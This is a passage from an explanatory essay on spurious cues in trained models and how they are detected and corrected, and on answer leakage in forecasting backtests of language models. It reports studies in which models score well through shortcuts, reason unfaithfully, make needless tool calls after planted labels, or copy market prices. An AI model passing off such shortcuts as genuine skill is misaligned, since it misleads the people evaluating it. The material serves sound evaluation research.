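The last experiment included cases in which the better decision had the worse outcome. Students imagined a classmate choosing decks for both of them, where a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer reds, but not after a red one. When both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and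 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing, although switching was the better decision in that case.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two outcomes. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Most participants thought the outcome should count, whereas 7 of the 8 students Baron and Hershey asked after their first experiment thought it should not. But the 44 participants in the replication who said it should not count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96).

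Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is still evidence about a decision's quality when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, and that we can learn from it about the odds in similar cases. Their bypass case already gave the odds, so the outcome added nothing.

How strongly an outcome suggests a bad decision depends on how much more likely that outcome is after a bad decision than after a good one. Suppose 8% of patients die when a surgeon selects them carefully and 16% die when the surgeon is careless, and we think there is a 10% chance that a particular surgeon is careless. One death should raise that chance to 18%, and one success should lower it only to about 9%. If 16 of the surgeon's next 100 patients die, the chance rises from 10% to 78%. This assumes the deaths are independent. They would be weaker evidence if a single infection on the ward had killed several of the patients.

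## How reliance on spurious cues arises in trained models and is detected

A model can learn to rely on a spurious cue even if no one makes a mistake in training it. Training reduces the model's average error on the training data, and a cue that correlates with the right answer in that data helps reduce the error, whether or not the correlation holds on new data. If the cue predicts the answer more reliably in the training data than the feature the developer intended the model to use, the model with the highest accuracy on that data will be one that follows the cue.

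### A cue that beats the real feature

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two equally common labels. Each case has a cue and a real feature, and each points to one of the labels. In the training data, the cue points to the right label in 95% of cases and the real feature in 85%. The two are independent given the label, so the real feature is no more likely to point to the wrong label when the cue does.

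Out of 2,000 such cases, we should expect the cue and the real feature to both be right in 1,615, only the cue in 285, only the real feature in 85, and neither in 15. When they conflict, the cue is right in 285 cases out of 370, or 77%, so the best classifier follows the cue.

| Test cases | Classifier that follows the cue | Classifier that follows the real feature |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 95% | 85% |
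| Only cases where the cue misleads | 0% | 85% |
| Cue has become random | 50% | 85% |

A developer who tests on held-out cases from the same source sees only the first row and will choose the classifier that follows the cue. That choice is harmless if the cue weakens only a little, because this classifier is still more accurate than the other as long as the cue is right in more than 85% of cases.

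A classifier that outputs probabilities would still make some use of the real feature. It would always favor the label indicated by the cue, but would give that label a probability of 99% when the cue and the real feature agree and 77% when they conflict. A model can therefore contain information about the real feature even if that feature never changes its answer, and some correction methods depend on this.

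Neural networks sometimes rely on a spurious cue even when the real feature predicts the label better. Delzer and Bender trained a network to tell dark squares from bright ones, using 800 images of a small square against a plain background. The square's brightness determined the label, while the background's brightness matched it in only 98% of images. When they tested the network on images whose background matched the label only half the time, it got 51.1% right overall and 1.8% right in its worst group. The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to favour whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn. Once a network has learned that feature, it makes few errors on the training data, so further training does little to make it learn another.

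The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 16 with misleading backgrounds, which it had presumably memorised. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models with very many parameters are especially prone to this. It also notes that a model may learn a shortcut that isn't inherently easier than the real feature, so simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation.

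### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. For an image, people usually display the scores as a heatmap. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) is one way to calculate them. It starts from the output, say a score of 6 for "horse", and passes that number backwards through the network one layer at a time. If unit i contributed an amount z_ij to unit j in the next layer, then i receives the relevance

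R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

In other words, each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose the output of 6 came from three units that contributed 5, 3 and −2. They receive relevance of 5, 3 and −2, which adds up to 6 again. If the first of them drew on two pixels in the ratio 4 to 1, those pixels receive 4 and 1 from it. Each step only divides what it receives, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the output:

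Σ_p R_p = f(x).

This *conservation rule* ensures that the map accounts for the whole output, with negative scores for pixels that counted against the label.

The best-known discovery made with LRP comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of the image and weighs up the results. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't. Over all 20 kinds of object, the network's average precision was 72% and the Fisher vector classifier's was 60%, but on horses the two were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

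The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags. The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

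### Sorting the maps into groups

Looking through thousands of maps takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy) to sort them. The first step is to make an LRP map for every image and shrink all the maps to the same size. The program then measures how similar the maps are. A common formula for the similarity of maps h_i and h_j is

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²),

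which gives 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they differ, at a rate set by σ. From the table of similarities the program calculates a series of numbers called eigenvalues. If the maps form four well-separated groups, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. A person then looks at examples from each group and decides what they have in common.

SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The Fisher vector classifier had used the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other signs of a riding event in another, and the source tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and the other of wide ones.

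SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the empty margins by repeating the edge pixels. This usually gave photographs of aeroplanes plain blue margins, which the network had learned to use as a cue. The researchers had missed this when they checked maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand.

Later tests of SpRAy were less encouraging. Delzer and Bender tried it on nine versions of five image datasets, most of which they had built so that a known cue matched the label in nearly all images of at least one class. They wanted SpRAy to pick out the few exceptions, and it did so almost perfectly for the squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background. For four of the nine versions, the groups it found were too poor to use. In a set of smiling and unsmiling faces, where the cue was a watermark's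 opacity, only 6 of the 30 images in one of SpRAy's small groups belonged there. Automatic sorting of the maps almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand on a plot, already knowing what they were looking for.

SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the one the researchers had planted. In a set of tissue images from two hospitals, the planted cue was a difference in colour, but SpRAy grouped a few images with a black bar across them. The bars happened to appear in only one class, so they may also have been a cue. Nobody had labelled them, and the researchers couldn't check this.

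### How attribution maps can mislead

All these methods can produce a map that looks right for a flawed model. For example, a classifier that depends on source tags may produce a sensible map for a horse photograph that has no tag. Delzer and Bender therefore warn against judging a model sound from a few maps. A pixel map also cannot separate two features that cover the same area, such as the texture and colour of a tissue sample.

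Different methods can also give different results for the same model. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The networks learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall, and LRP gave the tunnel more relevance as training went on. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, gave it none. The researchers could tell which map was more useful because they had watched the networks dig tunnels, but they could not have told from the maps alone.

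A map may also lead researchers to the wrong remedy. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to tell which of three hospital systems a chest X-ray came from. Some of its maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but those maps showed only the most influential spots. Covering the token would not be enough to hide the hospital system. When the researchers divided each X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

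The conservation rule doesn't solve these problems, because there are many ways to divide the output and still get the right total. For example, an X-ray might have two hospital marks. One classifier outputs 1 if it finds either mark, and another outputs 1 only if it finds both. A map that treats the marks alike gives each mark half the output in both cases, even though removing one mark would leave the first classifier's output at 1 and reduce the second's to 0.

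Defenders of attribution maps can accept all this and still use the maps to decide what to test. Nobody had thought of source tags or blue margins until a map highlighted them. But the maps can't confirm that the model depends on what they highlight, so researchers have to test that by changing the input.

### Editing the cue in or out

When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The same edit barely changed the neural network's answer, so the damage to the picture can't explain the failure. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". They had used the suspected cue to produce a particular wrong answer, as Pfungst did when he stayed bent forward until Clever Hans had tapped the wrong number of times.

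This kind of test can miss a cue that appears in several places. In the example with two hospital marks, removing only one would suggest that the first classifier used neither, so the tester would also have to remove both together. Editing can also create pictures unlike anything in the training data, and a model may fail on them for that reason alone. Making a similar edit to an unimportant part of the picture can help show whether this is happening.

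Normally the tester has to suspect a particular cue before editing it. *Counterfactual explainers* remove that requirement. They are designed to alter an image just enough to change the classifier's answer while keeping the image realistic, and a person then looks at what changed. Delzer and Bender show two altered images for a classifier of smiling faces. In one, the mouth became a smile. In the other, the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became more solid, which suggests that the classifier relied on the watermark. The method works less well when the viewer can't judge the result. For example, the researchers could not tell what was wrong with some altered images of breast cancer tissue.

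*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applied the same kind of edit to language-model agents, which decide when to search the web or run code. The study planted an invented index label in factual training questions, where searching is useful. When it later added the label to maths problems, where searching isn't useful, unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another.

The reverse experiment had hardly any effect. The researchers planted labels associated with code in maths training problems, then added them to factual questions. On one set of questions, the use of code fell by 0.3 points with one label and rose by 0.7 with another. On a second set, the largest rise was 3.8 points. The imbalance in the training data was the same in both experiments. A correlation in the data is therefore a reason to test whether the model relies on it, but not proof that it does.

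### Withholding the part that should matter

Another test removes the part of the input that ought to determine the answer. If a classifier still does well on what is left, the data contain a spurious cue. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of speech recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's. In the recordings, people with and without the disease describe the same picture to an interviewer. Earlier researchers had reported accuracies of up to 94%.

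Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on whole recordings and got 97.2%, well above the roughly 80% typical of other collections. They then removed everything but the silences and joined these into one clip per recording, without using the lengths of the individual pauses. A classifier trained on the silences got 98.9%. The same method got 57.3%, close to guessing, on silences from a Mandarin collection.

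The most likely cue was background noise, or something else about how the recordings were made. When Liu and colleagues filtered out steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on whole recordings. The same cleaning hardly changed the result for whole Mandarin recordings (81% before and 80.7% after), so it probably didn't destroy useful information about speech.

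A high score on silences shows that a cue is available, but a classifier trained on whole recordings might still ignore it. In the two-feature example, a classifier given only the cue would get 95% whether or not another classifier, given the full input, used that cue. For more direct evidence, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier only on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It still identified which participants had Alzheimer's with 83.1% accuracy. Interviewers may talk differently to people who are ill, which would be a genuine clue, but the equivalent figure for the Mandarin recordings was only 64.1%.

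Tests that withhold part of the input also miss cues that depend on how the parts relate. In *sentence inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Researchers found that models could do far better than chance from the second sentence alone, so that sentence contained cues. But showing a model only one of the sentences can't reveal whether it relies on words that the two share.

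### Accuracy by subgroup

A tester who suspects such a cue can divide the test cases into those where it points to the right answer and those where it points to the wrong one. In the two-feature example, the classifier that follows the cue gets 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, while the one that follows the real feature gets 85% in both.

Delzer and Bender give a naturally occurring example, a dataset of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs develop. The task is to tell dormant follicles from growing ones. The correct cue is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually larger as well. A network trained on these images was right 84.5% of the time overall, but 48.1% of the time in the worst of the four groups formed by stage and size.

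Sometimes the data contain too few cases where a cue gives the wrong answer, so researchers have to write their own. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this in HANS, a test set for sentence inference. They suspected that models assumed one sentence implied another whenever it contained all the other's words. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" does.

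The training data favored this rule. In MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 cases that supported it and 261 that contradicted it, so it was right in 89% of the cases where it applied. In 133 of the exceptions, only the first sentence contained a negation. A model could handle those with another crude rule, that such a mismatch means a contradiction. The word-overlap rule would then have 128 exceptions and be right in 94% of the remaining cases.

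HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. Half follow the word-overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it, and half break it. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four were nearly always right on the pairs that follow the rule, but most of their scores on the pairs that break it were below 10%, where guessing would have given 50%.

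To check whether the sentences were simply hard, the researchers also gave some of them to people. Online workers got 75% right when the second sentence followed from the first and 77% when it didn't, so their mistakes did not favour the rule as the models' did.

These models are now out of date, but researchers still use the same kind of comparison. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes experiments with language models trained on artificial arithmetic problems, in which certain values of one number were associated with particular answers. The researchers compared 1,000 ordinary test problems with 1,000 that all contained one of those values. Throughout training, the models were more likely to skip steps on the problems that all contained such a value.

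Subgroup tests are limited mainly because the tester must know which cue to look for and label every case for it, and because the most important group may be tiny. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, each of the smallest groups had only two images in the set used to choose between models, so a classifier guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

### Data from a new source

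A tester who doesn't know which cue a model relies on can test it on data from somewhere else. Zech and colleagues did this in 2018 for models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

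Much of the higher score came from recognising the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model ranks the sick patient higher, and in many of these pairs the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH. Recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within the same hospital, and the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Testing each hospital separately would therefore have pointed to the problem even without data from Indiana.

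A lower score at a new hospital can have other causes. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, while most at Mount Sinai were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed only the link between hospital and disease. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and divided the cases between the hospitals differently in each set.

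| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network that scored worst on X-rays from its training hospitals scored best on those from Indiana. When knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, the two scores were nearly equal. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is the same in both directions.

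Testing a model on data from a new source will not expose a cue that is also present there. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The drain is easy to see in an X-ray, and a network could learn to detect it instead of the collapse. Such a network might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients. To find this flaw, a tester would have to compare the network's performance on patients with and without drains.

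A model can rely on spurious cues even when it is used only at the hospital that supplied its training data. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and it made no mistakes on the test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the scanner as a cue when predicting pneumonia.

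### Correcting a model

The simplest correction is to remove the cue from the data, as Liu and colleagues did with the background noise. Researchers can also add cases in which relying on the cue gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training data by about 8% by adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, and most of the retrained models then did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but the simplest model's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

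The new examples can introduce new cues. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out pairs in which the first sentence was passive and the second followed from it, but kept similar pairs in which the second did not follow. BERT then scored 0% on the kind of pair they had left out, probably because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

A third approach changes what training rewards. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to give answers that don't depend on whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. The direction can be a spurious cue because patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from the front. The network did better on data from outside hospitals than one trained in the ordinary way.

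Delzer and Bender compared five methods for repairing a network that already relies on a cue. The table shows their results averaged over all nine dataset versions. The first column of figures is the mean accuracy of the four groups formed by combining the label and the cue, and the second is the accuracy of the worst group.

| Method | What it does | Mean of groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
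| None | Leaves the network as it was | 65% | 22% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on groups where it does badly | 71% | 48% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the pattern of internal activity that goes with the cue | 75% | 48% |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for responding to that pattern | 79% | 61% |
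| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Adds altered images that fooled the network, with their correct labels | 84% | 63% |

Group DRO trains for performance in the worst group instead of average performance, and this can change which classifier is best. In the two-feature example, the classifier that follows the cue has higher average accuracy but gets 0% in its worst group. The one that follows the real feature gets 85% in every group, so it would be the better classifier under group DRO.

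Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation had the best mean accuracy on six of the nine versions. It is the only one of the five methods that needs no labels for the cue, but it needs a teacher to judge whether an altered image really belongs to a new class. In these tests, a network trained on balanced data replaced the human expert as the teacher. The method failed on one version of the tissue images, where mean accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

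The ranking might change with more data. Most of the networks had only 800 training images, with as few as eight in the smallest groups. Deep Feature Reweighting works best with images from outside the network's training set, and here it had none. Every method except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation also needed labels showing which images contained the cue. When the researchers used SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones, RR-ClArC reduced the mean accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 68.8% instead of raising it.

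For language models, researchers have tried *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue in the prompt. According to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), this makes models follow cues less but doesn't teach them which cues to follow. A model trained this way could therefore also ignore a useful hint.

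Even measuring the effect was difficult. Some of the test prompts contained worked examples, and the models often answered all of those before the actual question. The scoring program read only the first line, so it graded the answer to the wrong question. After the researchers rescored these responses, the difference between one trained model and the original was close to zero. It was either a gain of 0.044 or a loss of 0.068, depending on how they counted responses that listed several answers.

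## How answers leak into tests on past events

A language model that forecasts world events can score well without any skill if it already has access to the outcomes. The surest way to prevent this is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait, but that can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore often use a *backtest*, in which they pick a past date, ask the model about events that were undecided then, and score the answers immediately.

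A backtest works only if the forecaster doesn't know what happened after the chosen date. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, points out in *Backtesting with LLMs* that nobody backtests human traders, because people can't choose to forget the past. Language models can't either, but a tester can ask about events after a model's training cutoff. FutureSearch gives the example of a model trained up to mid-2025, which could not have read who won New York's mayoral election that November.

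*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the evidence a forecaster receives from leakage through its training data. The choice of questions can also reveal answers, even if the forecaster receives no evidence and its training data doesn't cover the events.

### Leaks through the choice of questions

In 2021 someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester could use this question in a 2025 backtest because her death in 2022 settled the answer. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. As Paleka and colleagues explain, a forecaster can therefore work out that the answer is "no" just by knowing when the test takes place.

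The same problem arises whenever one answer can be confirmed early and the other only at the deadline. One dataset used questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036, so the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which leaves fewer questions.

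Some researchers get more questions by having a language model write them from news articles published after the chosen date. News mostly covers things that happened. A newspaper may report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but is much less likely to report that schools in Washington are staying open. The questions can also be suspiciously specific. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand, so its existence suggests that the answer is "yes".

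To find out how much such questions reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in one of these datasets and tested it on the later ones. The model predated the events and could not search the web. It still got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would have given 50%, and up to 80% of the four-option questions, where guessing would have given 25%. Like the classifier that detected Alzheimer's from silences, it did well without the information that should have determined its answers. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where people forecast events, it got only 55% and 59% right.

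One partial fix is to add slightly altered questions with the opposite answer. This reduces the bias towards "yes", but many questions remain too specific, and questions that nobody wrote are still missing. If a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists soon stop covering it, so a dataset based on news is unlikely to include a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster working in 2024 could easily have faced that question, and might have got it badly wrong.

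### Leaks through search

Most AI forecasters search the web before answering. In a backtest, researchers usually set the search engine to return only pages dated before a chosen day. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether this filter works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched Google for each of 393 settled Metaculus questions, allowing only pages dated before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. They did the same on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions and slightly fewer pages for each.

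A language model then read each page and rated how much it revealed about the outcome. About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff, though much of it was harmless. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one page had a leak of a given severity or worse.

| Severity of the leak | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, but no help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
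| Weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Direct answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These ratings contain some errors. On 134 pages that people had also rated, the model's ratings matched theirs 76% of the time, and most mismatches were one level apart.

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information got past the filters:

- Somebody had updated the page. For a question from 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023.
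- The page had newer material around the main text. For the same question, Google returned an article from 2016 with a "related articles" section that mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- The page gave a wrong date. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A second check based on the page's own date would also have let it through.
- The page left something out. A question from 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. Google returned a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and did not mention a war.

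Older questions had more leaks, probably because their pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

To measure how much the leaks help a forecaster, the researchers gave a language model different selections of the pages from Google and asked it to forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

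| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with a major leak or a direct answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Pages with a direct answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The researchers picked these 93 questions because Google returned at least one page that gave away the answer to each. The improvement from 0.242 to 0.108 therefore shows how much a leak can help when there is one, and the average gain over all 393 questions would probably be smaller. The model also received the leaked pages on their own, whereas an ordinary search would have mixed them with dozens of others. The pages without leaks hardly helped, so almost all of any apparent benefit from search on these questions would have come from leaks.

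In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared search results from before and after events were settled, a method that does not depend on choosing questions with leaks. In September 2026 they began recording what several search services returned for questions on *prediction markets*, sites where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Once the events had been settled, the researchers reran the same searches for 60 of the questions, with the date filters on.

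The filtered results nearly stated the outcome for 43% of the questions on one service, 60% on another and 92% on a third. When the researchers applied the same check to results recorded before the event, it flagged 10% of the questions, mostly false alarms or cases where the deciding fact was already public. A model that forecast from the recorded results had a Brier score of 0.224 (lower is better), compared with 0.137 and 0.080 when it used filtered results from the two services that leaked most.

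Search results can leak an answer even after every page containing later information is removed, because search engines choose and rank old pages using what has happened since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" among pages from before 2022 and got prominent results about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas didn't attack Israel on that date until 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned mostly neutral results, with no mention of the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815. A forecaster could learn from the October results that the date will matter without reading anything about the attack. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events caused this pattern, because they don't know what Google would have returned before 2022.

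A language model can also inspect each search result and hide any that contain later information. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that looks for dates after the cutoff and for direct answers to the question. It can catch a recent update on a page with an old date, which a date filter would miss. But some leaks will get through, and the search engine still selects results using information from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues add that hiding an updated page may help the forecaster unfairly, because the original version might have misled the forecaster.

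### Leaks through training data

A recent language model asked to forecast the winner of the 2022 World Cup can recall from its training data that Argentina won. Even if the question itself isn't in those data, later text about the same events can contain the answer, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains. For instance, an article about a country's 2024 budget might show whether the country had a recession in 2023.

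Testers therefore use events settled after the model's training cutoff, but the stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model hasn't seen the outcomes. Developers publish it to tell users when the model's information may be out of date, and it may cover only the main stage of training. Data collected later, such as users' ratings of answers, can contain newer information.

Paleka and colleagues give a possible example. The version of OpenAI's GPT-4o released in August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, it answered that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have learned the date from data after its stated cutoff, but it could also have guessed, because newspapers had already been discussing a November visit. FutureSearch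 says it has never seen this kind of leak in its own tests.

New facts can also reach a model through the instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, two months after that model's training cutoff.

A safer rule is to use only events settled after the model's release, since most developers don't change a model's weights after that. Paleka and colleagues also consider leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Both rules shorten the period that questions can come from, which was already shrinking because companies release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster. A backtest of a current model can therefore cover only a few months, and success at forecasting a few weeks ahead may not carry over to forecasts a year ahead.

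Testers can also ask a model to forecast without any search results and see whether it does suspiciously well. Tao and colleagues did this with GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after all their scored questions had been settled. It scored 0.266, slightly worse than it would have by answering 0.5 to every question, so it showed no sign of knowing the outcomes. But this score is an average, so the model could still have known the outcomes of a few questions.

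Owain Evans, an AI researcher, has suggested training a model only on text from before 2020 and asking it to predict events such as the Covid-19 pandemic. That would allow backtests over many years, but someone would have to train a new model, and the results might not apply to the models people use.

### Copying the crowd

A forecaster can also get a good score by copying the price on a prediction market. Unlike in the other cases, the price contains no information from the future. The forecast is well founded, since traders have usually weighed a lot of evidence and lose money when they are wrong. Someone who just wants to know whether an election will be close can reasonably rely on it. But the score is no evidence that the copier can forecast, and the copier would be no help with a question that has no market.

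Models can copy other people's forecasts even when the questions are still open. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from forecasting sites and shows entrants the crowd's forecast for each of these from ten days before their answers are due. The Institute also ran models it selected on the same questions with and without the crowd's forecast, so readers can see how much those models relied on it.

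In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the results on ForecastBench's scale, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores about 50. The models' median score was 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. A program that repeated the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. On these questions, most of the models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse on average.

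Forecasts close to the market price aren't always copied from it. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, noted in *Not So Fast*, its 2026 reply to claims about AI forecasters, that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. That strongly suggests copying, but two forecasters who read the same evidence and reason well will also reach similar forecasts. The superforecasters on ForecastBench saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Comparing a model's forecasts with and without the price gives better evidence of copying, because only the price changes.

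Tao and colleagues hid any search result that showed the market's price for the question. This prevents direct copying of the price, but an article may still include the views of traders or commentators without mentioning a price.

### Saving the web in advance

If search engines can't reliably show the web as it was on a past date, testers can save web pages before the outcomes are known. FutureSearch did this for a test called Bench to the Future. Its software agents collected 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question. The forecaster later searches these pages and has no other access to the internet. The first version had about 150 questions, and a later one has 1,500.

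Bench to the Future stores its pages so that they can't change, but El Lahib and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both point out that it ranks them with live Google Search. Later events may therefore still affect which pages the forecaster sees first. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) raises another problem: a forecaster can read only what the test's makers thought to collect. A system that would have found an obscure but decisive report outside that collection gets no credit for it.

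In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) avoided Google by building an archive of about 18 million posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, with its own search program. For each of 216 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, a model could read only posts and comments written before a set date, at least a day before the market closed. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. The largest proportional improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179.

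This design keeps answers from leaking through search, but the archive covers only what Reddit users discuss, and the design can't remove anything a model learned in training. Ye and colleagues addressed the training problem by using models released before the test period.

Their choice of questions created a subtler problem. They wanted questions that the archive could help answer, so they kept only those for which it contained strong evidence for the side that won, which they could do only because they already knew the outcomes. In real use, discussions sometimes point strongly to the wrong answer, and this selection would have removed many such cases. A model that relied uncritically on the archive would therefore score higher than it should, so the test probably overstates the gains from search.

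Even so, searching the archive sometimes made predictions worse. Many of the entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would reach number one that week. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually predicted that the song wouldn't. With the archive, they found fans' excitement about a new release and treated it as evidence that the song would reach number one.

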